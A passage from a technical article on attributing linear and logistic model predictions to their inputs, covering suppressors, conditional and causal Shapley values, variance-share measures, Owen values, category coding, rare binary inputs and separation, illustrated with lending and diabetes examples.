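|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 145 | 115 | 0.4 | +12.0 |
| Carbohydrates | 100 | 60 | −0.16 | −6.4 |

The predicted probability is 15%, no higher than before the test. With the same reading after an average breakfast, it would be 99%. Carbohydrates have an absolute share of 35%. Their contribution is negative because the large breakfast explains much of the high reading, which makes the reading weaker evidence of diabetes. The negative sign could be misread as showing that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

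Martin and Haufe show that conditional Shapley values have the same problem, and propose a causal version called cc-Shapley, for "causal context". The ordinary version measures a feature's effect when the other features have been *observed*, and the causal version measures it when someone has *set* them. If someone set a patient's glucose to 145, the level would no longer be evidence of diabetes or of breakfast. Learning about the breakfast would then not change the estimated risk, so carbohydrates get no credit. Setting the breakfast to 100 grams of carbohydrates makes the glucose reading easier to interpret, so glucose gets the credit for the correction.

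In the signal-and-noise example, if input 2 causes the noise in input 1, the cc-Shapley values are 3.25 for input 1 and 0 for input 2. They no longer add up to the prediction of 1, so turning them into percentages of the prediction would make little sense.

Other examples in the paper show that suppression can reverse the sign of an informative feature's contribution. In a simulation with glucose, long-term blood sugar and body mass index (BMI), a high BMI went with a higher risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values were negative, while its cc-Shapley values were positive. In real measurements of eight proteins, the protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values kept the positive association.

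To use the method, researchers must know which features cause which, and they usually can't determine this from observational data. The calculation also requires fitting two models for every feature and every combination of other features, which is impractical for large models.

### Is the suppressor's credit a false positive?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the researchers behind these tests, proposes that a method should give an input importance only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome. The paper argues that people rely on this association when they use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the world. For example, a doctor who sees that carbohydrates lowered a patient's predicted risk might recommend eating more of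 them at breakfast, or reject an excellent model because the contribution seems absurd.

The model does use the suppressor and would be worse without it. In the signal-and-noise example, if the signal and noise each have a variance of 1, dropping input 2 from the formula leaves an average squared error of 1, which is no better than always guessing the signal's average. Refitting the model to input 1 alone reduces the error to 0.5, but the error with both inputs is zero. In the clinic example, if everyone with a predicted probability above 50% were diagnosed with diabetes, the best model with both inputs would miss about 6% of patients who have it, and the best model with glucose alone would miss about 21%.

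The two sides describe different changes. If a clerk enters 10 extra grams of carbohydrates on the patient's form, the log-odds fall by 1.6. If the patient actually eats 10 extra grams, glucose also rises by 4, which adds 1.6 back to the log-odds and leaves the prediction unchanged. A contribution describes the clerk's edit, where one input changes and the others stay fixed. People who call the contribution a false positive are usually thinking of what happens when the patient eats more, or of the relationship between breakfast and diabetes.

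| Question | Answer for carbohydrates |
|---|---|
| How did the number on the form affect this patient's score? | It lowered the log-odds by 6.4 |
| Should the clinic keep recording breakfasts? | Yes, because the model would miss more cases without them |
| Do patients with diabetes eat different breakfasts? | No, and the pattern's entry is 0 |
| Would a larger breakfast reduce the risk of diabetes? | No |

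"False positive" is therefore a fair description if someone presents the contribution as evidence about diabetes, but not if they present it as a description of the formula. A chart labelled "importance" doesn't make clear which one it shows. Requiring an association with the outcome can also exclude inputs that matter only in combination. For example, if an outcome is the product of two independent inputs that are each equally likely to be −1 or 1, neither input alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it.

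The distinction also matters for sensitive attributes. In an example from the benchmark paper by Wilming and colleagues, the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model would use the patient's sex to adjust the marker, so sex could get a large contribution despite being unrelated to the disease. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, where a non-zero weight on a protected attribute could mean that the model uses it to predict job performance, or that it removes the attribute's effect from other inputs. An auditor can't tell which from the contribution alone, and would need to check how the inputs are related in the data.

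When the people building a model know that one input corrects another, they can report the two together. The patient's glucose and carbohydrates together contribute 12.0 − 6.4 = 5.6, which a report could label "glucose, adjusted for breakfast". The loan applicant's late payments and processor breakdowns together contribute 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4, which is what three late payments alone would contribute. Combining the inputs doesn't change the total of all the contributions, and the applicant doesn't have to wonder why the processor's breakdowns count as part of their credit history.

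## How can credit be divided among correlated inputs?

Weight times distance from the average credits an input only for its own term in the formula. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, they should arguably share the credit, because someone who knows one can guess most of what the other would add. *Conditional Shapley values* share credit this way for single predictions by inferring the missing inputs from the known ones.

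Take a model that ignores the second of its two inputs:

prediction = 1 × input 1 + 0 × input 2

Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal (Gaussian) with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose both are 1. The best guess for a missing input is the correlation times the known one, so someone who knows only input 2 expects a prediction of 0.9.

| Order | Change from input 1 | Change from input 2 |
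|---|---|---|
| Input 1 first | +1 | 0 |
| Input 2 first | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.45** |

An input that the model ignores gets 45% of the credit. Its marginal Shapley value would be zero.

The same steps work for any weights w, values x and correlation ρ. Input 2 adds w₂x₂ + ρw₁x₂ if it comes first and w₂x₂ − ρw₂x₁ if it comes second. The average is its ordinary contribution plus a transfer from input 1:

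transfer = (ρ / 2) × (w₁x₂ − w₂x₁)

The transfer can also go the other way. If input 2 were −1 and input 1 still 1, the conditional values would be 1.45 for input 1 and −0.45 for input 2. From input 2 alone, we would expect an output of −0.9, so input 1 gets extra credit for correcting that estimate.

### Body mass index in a mortality model

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in American health survey data on 25,535 people. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so BMI's marginal Shapley values were zero. When the researchers included BMI among the features to explain, its conditional Shapley values were not zero, because BMI is correlated with features the model uses, and the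 other features became relatively less important.

Conditional values therefore depend on which features someone chooses to list, including features the model doesn't use. In the two-input example, input 1 gets all the credit if it is the only one listed, but 55% if input 2 is also listed. Adding an unused feature to the list doesn't change the marginal values.

This sensitivity can be useful. After a lender removes a protected attribute from its model, other features may still carry much the same information, and a large conditional value for the attribute would be a warning of this. Chen and colleagues point out that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find such proxies.

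### Describing the model or describing the data

The same paper argues that the choice of Shapley value should depend on the goal, with marginal values used to understand how a particular model works and conditional values used to learn about the world. It supports each recommendation with an experiment.

For the first, the researchers trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. The experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because this result was guaranteed. Setting a feature to its average removes exactly its centred contribution, so no other order can lower a linear score faster.

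The other experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, plus noise, and trained a lasso model to predict it. Ranking genes by their average absolute conditional value recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did. Lasso tends to keep one of several similar genes, sometimes the wrong one, and conditional values give some credit to those it dropped. Credit can also be shared during training. When the researchers replaced lasso with the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, marginal values recovered more of the 40 genes.

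Supporters of marginal values object that an input the model ignores should get no credit, which is the sensitivity axiom applied to the model. Chen and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey that conditional values satisfy a similar axiom, under which a feature gets zero credit if learning it never changes the expected prediction. BMI doesn't meet that condition, because learning it changes our guess about waist circumference and therefore the expected prediction.

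Supporters of conditional values object that marginal ones rely on impossible cases, such as one person's weight combined with another's BMI. This is a serious concern for a flexible model, which may give strange outputs on inputs unlike its training data. It matters less for a linear model, where a feature's contribution is the same whatever the other features are.

"True to the data" is also an overstatement. Conditional values describe how the *model's* expected prediction changes as we learn the values of more inputs, so they reflect the model's mistakes. They also give credit to suppressors, as the signal-and-noise example showed.

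Their best argument may be stability. Return to the lender's two credit bureaus, whose records have a correlation of 0.95, and suppose that they are unrelated to the other features. Each bureau reports a default for one applicant in ten, so the running applicant is 0.9 above average on both. Using these distances in the transfer formula gives:

| Weights (A, B) | Marginal values | Conditional values |
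|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1.80 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.86 |
| 1, 1 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| 5, −3 | 4.50 and −2.70 | 1.08 and 0.72 |

The three models make almost the same predictions and have similar conditional values. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) show more generally, in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, that conditional values stay close when two models make similar predictions on realistic data, while marginal values can differ widely. A lender that retrains its model every few months might reasonably prefer conditional values, so that its explanations don't change each time. But finding out what would happen if bureau B's record were wrong requires the marginal values, because the three models respond very differently to that error.

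Conditional values are also harder to calculate. If we want to know what to expect from people who are 5.879 feet tall, there may be nobody else of exactly that height in the data. Researchers can average over people of similar height, train another model to fill in the missing features, or assume a normal distribution. With that last assumption, the best guess for the missing features is

their averages + (covariances of missing with known) × (inverse of the known features' covariance matrix) × (known values − their averages)

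The number of combinations still doubles with each added feature, but for a linear model, the 2020 paper shows how to do this part of the work once and reuse the result for every case. If the inputs are not close to normally distributed, the answers can be badly wrong, and it is hard to tell by how much.

### Covariance shares

Percentages for a whole dataset often divide up the variance of the outcome. *R squared*, or R², is the proportion of that variance that a model explains. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each input's share of R² is the variance of its contribution divided by the variance of the outcome. Correlated inputs also have covariances between their contributions, which have to be divided among the inputs.

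*Covariance shares* split each covariance equally between the two inputs involved:

covariance share of input i = covariance of its contribution with the outcome / sum of these covariances for all inputs

For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, using the prediction instead of the outcome gives the same shares on the training data. According to Grömping, Paul Hoffman proposed the measure in 1960 and John Pratt gave a justification for it in 1987, which is why many people call it Pratt's measure.

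In the signal-and-noise model, input 1 contributes signal + noise and input 2 contributes −noise. If the signal and the noise are independent, each with variance 1, these contributions have covariances of 1 and 0 with the signal. Input 1 therefore gets 100% and input 2, the suppressor, gets 0%, just as its entry in Haufe's pattern is 0. A covariance share is the input's weight times its entry in the pattern, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. An input therefore gets zero if the model ignores it or if it has no correlation with the prediction.

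An input's share is negative when its weight and its correlation with the outcome have opposite signs. Suppose the outcome is the part of the loan score that comes from the two bureaus, with weights of 5 for bureau A and −3 for bureau B. The variance of that part is proportional to 25 + 9 − 2 × 15 × 0.95 = 5.5. Bureau B's records tend to rise with the outcome, but their weight is negative, so B's contribution tends to fall as the outcome rises. On the same scale, the covariance between B's contribution and the outcome is 9 − 15 × 0.95 = −5.25, so B's share is −95% and A's is 195%.

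Most authors reject the measure because of these negative shares. Grömping considers it indispensable that a share of variance not be negative. A negative share correctly means that a contribution usually moves in the opposite direction from the outcome, but it is hard to interpret as a fraction.

A share of zero can be misleading too, because the suppressor's 0% does not mean that the model could do without it.

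### The Lindeman-Merenda-Gold measure

Richard Lindeman, Peter Merenda and Ruth Gold proposed a different split in 1980. They add the inputs to a model one at a time, refit the model after each addition, and record how much R² rises. Each input's rise depends on the order, so they average it over every possible order. The result is a Shapley value in which the payoff is R² instead of a prediction. Other researchers have reinvented the measure several times, under names such as hierarchical partitioning.

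In the signal-and-noise example, input 1 alone explains half the variance of the signal, input 2 alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it.

| Order of entry | Gain from input 1 | Gain from input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 2 first | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

The suppressor now gets 25%, compared with a covariance share of 0%, because this method refits the weights. If we instead keep the original weights and delete terms, input 1 alone leaves the average squared error unchanged, input 2 alone raises it by 1, and both together reduce it by 1. Averaging over the two orders then gives 100% and 0%, the same as the covariance shares.

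Adding an input and refitting can never lower R² on the training data, so no share is negative. The shares also stay closer together when weights are unstable:

| Weights (A, B) | Covariance shares | Lindeman-Merenda-Gold |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 100% / 0% | 55% / 45% |
| 1, 1 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| 5, −3 | 195% / −95% | 64% / 36% |

With weights of (2, 0), bureau B gets 45% even though the best model ignores it. Grömping defends this for people who want to know about causes, because an input with a weight of zero may still affect the outcome through other inputs, as in the earlier example of steady employment. But the measure would also give the input a share if it had no effect. Grömping sees the more equal shares as a precaution when nobody knows whether the input has an effect, and they aren't evidence either way.

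Barry Feldman designed a variant that gives no credit to any input whose weight is zero. It averages the same gains but counts some orders more than others. In the signal-and-noise example, the order starting with input 1 counts for two thirds of the average, which raises the suppressor's share to 33%. In Grömping's simulations, the variant's results were distinctly less stable when inputs were positively correlated.

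Grömping also cautions that these splits are less useful for choosing where to intervene than users may think, because an intervention can change the correlations among the inputs, and therefore the variance that the percentages describe. But if there is no agreed theory of how the inputs affect the outcome, Grömping considers inputs with large shares natural candidates for intervention.

### Owen values

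With conditional values, the applicant's two bureau records receive about 0.9 each, less than the 1.6 for late payments, although the prior default contributes 1.8 in total. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, describe this as a general problem in models with many similar inputs, where the credit can be divided into such small shares that an important factor drops to the bottom of the ranking. They were concerned with refusal notices, which would omit a factor ranked that low.

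The *Owen value* limits this by grouping related features. It averages over orders in which all the features in one group are added before any from the next. This divides credit first among the groups and then within them.

Suppose a lender adds 2.0 to the score if *any* of three bureaus has a default on file, and compares an applicant with defaults at all three to one with none. The first bureau counted adds the whole 2.0, and the others add nothing. The lender groups bureaus A and B because they belong to the same company.

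| | Bureau A | Bureau B | Bureau C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Owen value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The Owen value leaves out the two orders in which C arrives between A and B. If the first company supplied ten records instead of two, C would still get 1.00, but its Shapley value would fall to 0.18. The Owen value is therefore useful when a lender has several versions of the same measurement. *Why Groups Matter* gives the example of past-due payments counted over different periods.

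Grouping also saves time. With 30 features in six groups of five, the Owen value requires 512 comparisons per feature, while the ordinary Shapley value requires about 537 million.

According to FinRegLab, some lenders have begun using Owen values for machine-learning models with similar or correlated variables. The more common method is still to calculate each feature's contribution separately, then add up the contributions in each group. That method would give the first company in the three-bureau example 1.33 instead of 1.00. BBVA AI Factory's *Shapley and Owen values for model output explainability* reports that the choice of method can significantly change the interpretation of a model with strongly correlated features.

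For a linear score explained with marginal values, the choice makes no difference. Each feature adds the same amount wherever it comes in the order, so leaving out some orders doesn't change the average. A lender with a linear model can add up the centred contributions in each group.

The results depend on how the features are grouped. Bureaus A and C play identical roles in the three-bureau rule, yet C gets twice as much credit. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) note in *Dimensions of Power* that Owen values can treat identical features differently if they belong to different groups. They also warn against comparing set-based scores calculated with different groupings. FinRegLab adds that correlation alone does not justify combining features in a refusal notice.

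Grouping correlated features has one good statistical justification. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that if the groups are independent of one another, marginal and conditional Owen values give each group the same total. The choice between describing the model and describing the data therefore matters only within a group. In the bureau example, marginal and conditional Shapley values both give the pair 1.8, whatever the model's weights.

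### Accuracy on new data

R² on the training data doesn't show which inputs help a finished model make good predictions later. Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, splits a fixed model's accuracy on any dataset, without refitting. Accuracy here means the reduction in average squared error compared with always predicting the mean. If the contributions are centred on that dataset, the part due to input i is

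2 × covariance(outcome, contribution i) − covariance(prediction, contribution i)

The formula is correct. Hentschel derives it from a theorem of Euler's, but it also follows from expanding the squared error. The improvement is twice the covariance of the outcome and the prediction, minus the variance of the prediction. Since the prediction is a sum of contributions, both terms split exactly among those contributions.

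With ordinary least squares, this formula gives the same result as covariance shares on the training data, but the two can differ on new data. Suppose the second electrode in the signal-and-noise example comes loose and picks up unrelated noise, also with a variance of 1. The model's accuracy is now −1, which is worse than guessing the average. The formula gives 0 for input 1 and −1 for input 2, so the fault can be traced to the second electrode. Covariance shares would stay at 100% and 0%.

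In Hentschel's simulations, the largest difference between the two sets of percentages on new data was typically about 3 percentage points when the true R² was 0.30, but 59 points when it was 0.02. The denominator of the percentages is close to zero for such a weak model, so it would be better to report the contributions themselves. They are averages over cases, so their standard errors are easy to calculate.

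Hentschel's method is less novel than its presentation suggests. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) and *The anatomy of out-of-sample forecasting accuracy* had already used Shapley values to split a model's performance among its features. Hentschel adds a simple formula that needs no simulation. The formula still divides every overlap equally, so strongly correlated features can have unstable or negative shares, and Hentschel recommends adding up their shares in groups.

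### Choosing a method

The table applies each method to the signal-and-noise model. The results for a single case use a signal of 1 and noise of 10.

| Question | Method | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did each input change this prediction through the formula? | Centred contribution, or marginal Shapley value | 11 | −10 |
| How did learning each input change the expected prediction? | Conditional Shapley value | 3.25 | −2.25 |
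| Whose contributions rise and fall with the outcome? | Covariance share | 100% | 0% |
| How much does each input add to R², averaged over models of different sizes? | Lindeman-Merenda-Gold | 75% | 25% |
| How did each input affect a fixed model's accuracy on new data? | Hentschel's split, with the loose electrode | 0 | −1 |

Centred contributions, with closely related features added together, are the safest choice for a refusal letter. Conditional values could give credit to a feature that the lender's model doesn't use, as happened with BMI.

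Anyone deciding whether to stop collecting an input should refit the model without it and compare the predictions on new data, rather than rely on any of these methods. With weights of (2, 0), the lender could cancel its subscription to bureau B without changing the model's predictions, even though B's Lindeman-Merenda-Gold share is 45%. Removing the working second electrode and refitting the model would halve the explained variance, even though that electrode's shares are only 0% and 25%.

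## What goes wrong when inputs are binary or nearly so?

The prior default in the loan example is a *binary input*, meaning it is either 0 or 1. Its contribution, measured from zero, is either nothing or its whole weight of 2.0. The contribution from late payments grows in proportion to their number, so someone with five gets five times the contribution of someone with one.

Suppose the lender also runs a fraud check that adds one point for each of 40 warning signs. Each sign present gets a 20% share if the applicant has five signs and a 50% share if the applicant has two, regardless of which signs they are. If the weights differ, a sign with a weight of 2 gets twice the share of a sign with a weight of 1 whenever both are present. However many applicants the lender checks, the percentages add no information beyond the list of weights and a record of which signs each applicant had.

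Centring a binary input changes its contributions, but there are still only two possible values. If q is the proportion of cases that have the input, the contribution is weight × (1 − q) when the input is present and −weight × q when it is absent.

### Almost binary inputs

A *near-binary input* almost always has a value close to one of two numbers, usually 0 and 1. If five inputs have equal weights and four of them are exactly 1, the fifth has a 19.2% share when its value is 0.95 and a 20.8% share when it is 1.05. A chart of such percentages still mostly shows the weights, although it looks like a measure of how strongly each input responded to the case.

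Inputs with values close to 0 can add up to a large share of the total if there are enough of them. Suppose a model has five active inputs, each with a value and weight of 1, and a thousand idle inputs, each with a value of 0.01 and a weight of 1. The idle inputs contribute 10 in total and the active ones 5, so each active input's share is under 7%, compared with 20% if the idle values were exactly 0.

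Researchers often describe a neural network's activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activity as a combination of features, most of them zero in any one case. These features are not naturally binary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that an active feature can take a wide range of strengths, so an explanation must either account for the strength or claim that it doesn't matter. The paper tests the second option by replacing each value with one of two levels, depending on which side of a threshold it falls, and measuring how much worse the model performs. The same test would work for a linear model. If the predictions hardly change, small differences in an input's value are not worth explaining.

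One can also make the features binary from the start. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders whose features could only be 0 or 1. The features were easier to interpret, but they reproduced the network's activity less accurately, and more of them were uninterpretable and active extremely often. Ordinary autoencoders had slightly better interpretability scores after adjusting for how often features were active.

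### When absence is informative

With a baseline of zero, an absent input contributes nothing, even if its absence is the strongest point in the applicant's favor. Nine in ten of the lender's applicants have no prior default. Their scores are 2.0 lower than they would be with one, but multiplying weight by value gives a contribution of zero.

Neural networks can rely on absences too. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, use the example of telling an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel, where it helps to check that the spaniel's distinctive features are missing. A unit can do this with a negative weight on a spaniel detector and a positive input from elsewhere. Suppose its score is

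setter score = 2 × setter features − 3 × spaniel features

For a photograph of a setter, the contributions are 2 and 0, so the spaniel detector seems irrelevant. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend also explaining the setter score on photographs of *other* breeds. On a spaniel, the detector contributes −3, which shows that the setter score depends on the absence of spaniel features. They caution that a negative contribution alone is not proof, because attribution methods for deep networks can be noisy.

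Centring gives an absent input a nonzero contribution, but the size depends on how common the input is. The missing spaniel features contribute +1.5 to the setter score if half the photographs show spaniels, but only +0.03 if one in a hundred does. Spaniel photographs would be a better reference group for explaining why the network labelled the photograph "setter" rather than "spaniel", and using them gives a contribution of +3.

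*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark test for meaningful zeros. Its motivating example is a heart rate of 0, which should ideally get a non-zero attribution because it is relevant to a patient's prognosis. But the benchmark calculates its correct answers by resetting each input to zero, which changes nothing if the input is already zero. A method can therefore get a perfect score while giving the heart rate an attribution of zero, so the results don't show which methods handle meaningful zeros well.

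### Coding and reference categories

Whoever builds the model has to choose which answer counts as 1. The lender could replace "prior default" with "clean record", which is 1 for people who have never defaulted. Every score stays the same if the weight becomes −2.0 and the intercept rises from −3 to −1. But the default of the applicant in the running example now contributes 0 instead of 2.0, and the absolute share of late payments rises from 50% to 67%.

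Chen and colleagues give an example with a linear model that uses height, weight and sex. With a baseline of zero, a man's sex contributes 0 if the model codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes them as 1. The first coding suggests that being male made no difference, and the second that it lowered the prediction, although both models make the same predictions. Using the average as the baseline removes the conflict. If half the people in the data are men, a man's sex contributes −5 and a woman's +5 under either coding.

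Inputs with more than two categories add another choice. According to UCLA's *How do I interpret the coefficients of an effect-coded variable*, the usual method creates a 0/1 column for every category except one. Each weight is then a difference from the omitted category, called the *reference category*. Suppose the lender records whether applicants are owners, tenants or lodgers, with weights of 0, 1 and 3. Owners make up 50% of applicants, tenants 30% and lodgers 20%.

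| Reference category | Owner | Tenant | Lodger | Average | Tenant, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tenant | −1 | 0 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lodger | −3 | −2 | 0 | −2.1 | 0.1 |

Being a tenant contributes 1, 0 or −2 to the score, depending on which category the lender omitted. The intercept shifts to compensate, so nobody's score changes. The centred contribution is 0.1 in all three cases.

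*Effect coding*, an alternative that UCLA also describes, measures each category from the plain average of the three categories. That average is 4/3 when owners are at 0, so a tenant gets −0.33. The centred contribution has a different sign because centring weights each category by its share of people, and half of the people are owners.

Economists have the same problem when they study wage gaps. They divide the gap between two groups into a part explained by the groups' characteristics and an unexplained part, which comes from differences in the weights and intercepts. *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1999) shows that a categorical variable's contribution to the unexplained part depends on the reference category. Suppose half the workers in each group belong to a union, and members earn $1 an hour more than non-members in one group and $3 more in the other.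 Union status contributes +$1 to the unexplained gap if non-members are the reference category, and −$1 if members are. *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (2003) traces the problem to the difficulty of separating a regression's intercept from its 0/1 variables.

The variable's contribution to the explained part doesn't have this problem, because it multiplies weights by differences between the groups' averages. But *The omitted base category problem* notes that only the variable's total is stable there, and the contributions of its individual columns still change.

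Merging categories can also make a variable look less important. If housing is unrelated to the other features, its average absolute centred contribution is 0.90 with three categories. If the lender merges owners with lodgers and refits the model, the merged group's average is 0.86, close to the tenants' 1, so housing's average absolute centred contribution falls to 0.06. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports a similar effect with race. When the researchers kept one racial category at a time, grouped the others together and retrained the classifier, the average SHAP value of race fell in every version and importance shifted to other features. An auditor should therefore ask how a sensitive attribute was coded before accepting that it had little influence.

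### Adding up coded columns

The model uses two columns for housing, but a report should combine them into one number. With owners as the reference category, a tenant gets +0.7 from the tenant column and −0.6 from the lodger column. With lodgers as the reference category, the same tenant gets +1.5 from the owner column and −1.4 from the tenant column. Both pairs add up to 0.1. A chart that listed the columns separately would show two large, opposing effects for an applicant whose housing is almost exactly average.

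For a linear model, adding up marginal Shapley values is correct because each is a centred contribution. Similarly, Mayer (2022) shows in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* that when a model adds a feature's effect to the rest, the feature's SHAP values follow that effect, apart from a constant shift.

With conditional Shapley values, adding up the columns can give the wrong sign, even for a linear model. Suppose the model ignores housing and uses one other feature, whose contribution averages 0 for owners, 1 for tenants and 3 for lodgers. The overall average is 0.9. Housing still gets some credit, because it helps to predict the other feature. For a tenant:

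| Housing as one feature | Tenant column | Lodger column | Columns added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.18 | −0.04 |

When housing is a single feature, learning it first raises the expected prediction from 0.9 to 1 and learning it second changes nothing, so its value is 0.05, the average of the two changes. When housing is split into columns, we can also learn only that the applicant is not a lodger. That lowers the expected prediction to 0.375 and pulls housing's total below zero.

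Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, found such changes of sign in a model with three numerical inputs whose weights depended on a category. They recommend treating all of a category's columns as one player in the Shapley calculation, and prove that this gives the same values as using the original, uncoded category.

Marginal values can also fail to add up if the model contains interactions. When the columns vary separately, the calculation includes people marked as both tenant and lodger, and a decision tree's output for these impossible applicants can be arbitrary. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) says it is a common misconception that the columns' Shapley values can be added up. It proves that adding up their Owen values, with each category's columns as a group, gives the right answer.

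The mistake can affect rankings in practice. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021) used census data and a model with four categorical variables to predict income. Adding up the columns instead of grouping them changed the ranking of the variables for 10% of 5,000 people. Documentation from the software company Seldon reports that the two methods agree in its example, but that doesn't show they agree for other models.

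### Rare inputs

An input with a weight of 2.0 has the following centred contributions:

| Frequency | If present | If absent | Average absolute contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 1.98 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 1.998 | −0.002 | 0.004 |

The last column is 2 × |weight| × q × (1 − q). At a frequency of 0.1%, the input would probably be missing from any chart of average importance, where late payments score 1.44. But for the one applicant in a thousand who has it, the input contributes more than the 1.6 from the example applicant's five late payments. A chart for the whole model could avoid this omission by listing each binary input's frequency and its contribution when present.

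An input that is almost always present causes the opposite problem if the baseline is zero. It accounts for a share of nearly everyone's score without distinguishing those people from one another, as residential status does in the MathWorks scorecard.

Rarity also affects the weight itself if training penalizes large weights. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive formulas for a binary input that is uncorrelated with the others. The key quantity is q − q², the input's variance, which is small for rare inputs. Without noise, a true positive weight w becomes

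lasso: w − λ / (n × s²), or zero if that is negative

ridge: w × s² / (s² + λ / n)

if the input stays coded as 0 and 1. Here n is the number of rows and s is the input's standard deviation, the square root of q − q².

 Dividing the input by s before training changes the s² in the lasso formula to s, so rarity matters less. For ridge, it removes the effect of rarity altogether. With a true weight of 2.0 and λ equal to 5% of n, the fitted weights are:

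| Frequency | Lasso, 0/1 input | Lasso, input divided by s | Ridge, 0/1 input | Ridge, input divided by s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.83 | 1.29 | 1.90 |
| 1% | 0 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.90 |

An input found in 1% of cases could therefore contribute nothing or 1.50 under the same lasso penalty, depending on how the inputs are scaled, a step many people regard as routine. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing by the variance instead would make the lasso weight independent of frequency too, but estimates for rare inputs become noisier because the penalty shrinks them less. When Larsson and Wallin divided each input in one of their real datasets by its standard deviation, the five largest lasso weights were between 1.4 and 1.8. When they divided by the largest absolute value instead, which leaves 0/1 inputs unchanged,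 two of the five became zero and the others fell to 0.78 or less.

### Perfect separation

Without a penalty, a logistic model can have the opposite problem. Suppose ten past borrowers had a rare warning sign and all ten defaulted. Their other features put each of them at a score of −3. Logistic regression normally chooses the weights with the highest *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the outcomes in the data. For these ten borrowers, a larger weight is always better:

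| Weight of the sign | Predicted default probability | Log-likelihood of the ten outcomes | Sign's share for a new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | −6.9 | 33% |
| 6 | 95% | −0.49 | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | −0.009 | 63% |
| 20 | 99.999996% | −0.0000004 | 77% |

The last column gives the sign's absolute share for someone with the same late payments and years in the job as the applicant in the running example, but no prior default. The log-likelihood approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite weight maximizes it. This is *separation*, which occurs when an input, or a weighted sum of inputs, perfectly predicts the outcome for some or all cases. *Bring More Data!* gives the simplest case, a two-by-two table with one empty cell. Here, the empty cell is for borrowers who had the sign and repaid.

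Software still reports a number, because it stops once the improvements become small enough. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) shows this in R, where the weights grow at each step while the log-likelihood flattens out. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* reports that estimates from the same data can vary considerably between programs because their stopping rules differ. The difference between shares of 63% and 77% could therefore be due entirely to the choice of software.

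*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) explains that finite weights can't produce a predicted probability of exactly 0 or 1, so such a prediction indicates that a weight is heading to infinity, not that the outcome is certain.

Separation is most common in small samples. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18% of simulated samples with 49 observations, 3% of those with 98 and none of those with 490. Rare outcomes have a similar effect. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) found that ordinary logistic regression was often unstable in simulations with three inputs, 100 cases and an outcome that occurred about 1% of the time.

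Even in a large dataset, a rare input can get an extreme weight. If only three of a lender's million past borrowers had some warning sign, and each had a 30% chance of defaulting, there is a 37% chance that all three had the same outcome. In most of those cases, all three would have repaid, and the model would give the warning sign a huge negative weight, as if it made default almost impossible.

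The usual remedies are a ridge penalty, a prior distribution for the weights, or a penalty that David Firth proposed in 1993. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) discusses why Firth's method gives finite weights even under separation. If the warning sign is the only input, the method is equivalent to adding half a default and half a repayment to each group of borrowers, those with the sign and those without it. Ten defaults out of ten then become odds of 10.5 to 0.5, and the weight is about 6.0 if everyone else has log-odds of −3. With three defaults out of three, it would be about 4.9. These are reasonable estimates, but the data only show that the weight is large, and the penalty determines how large.

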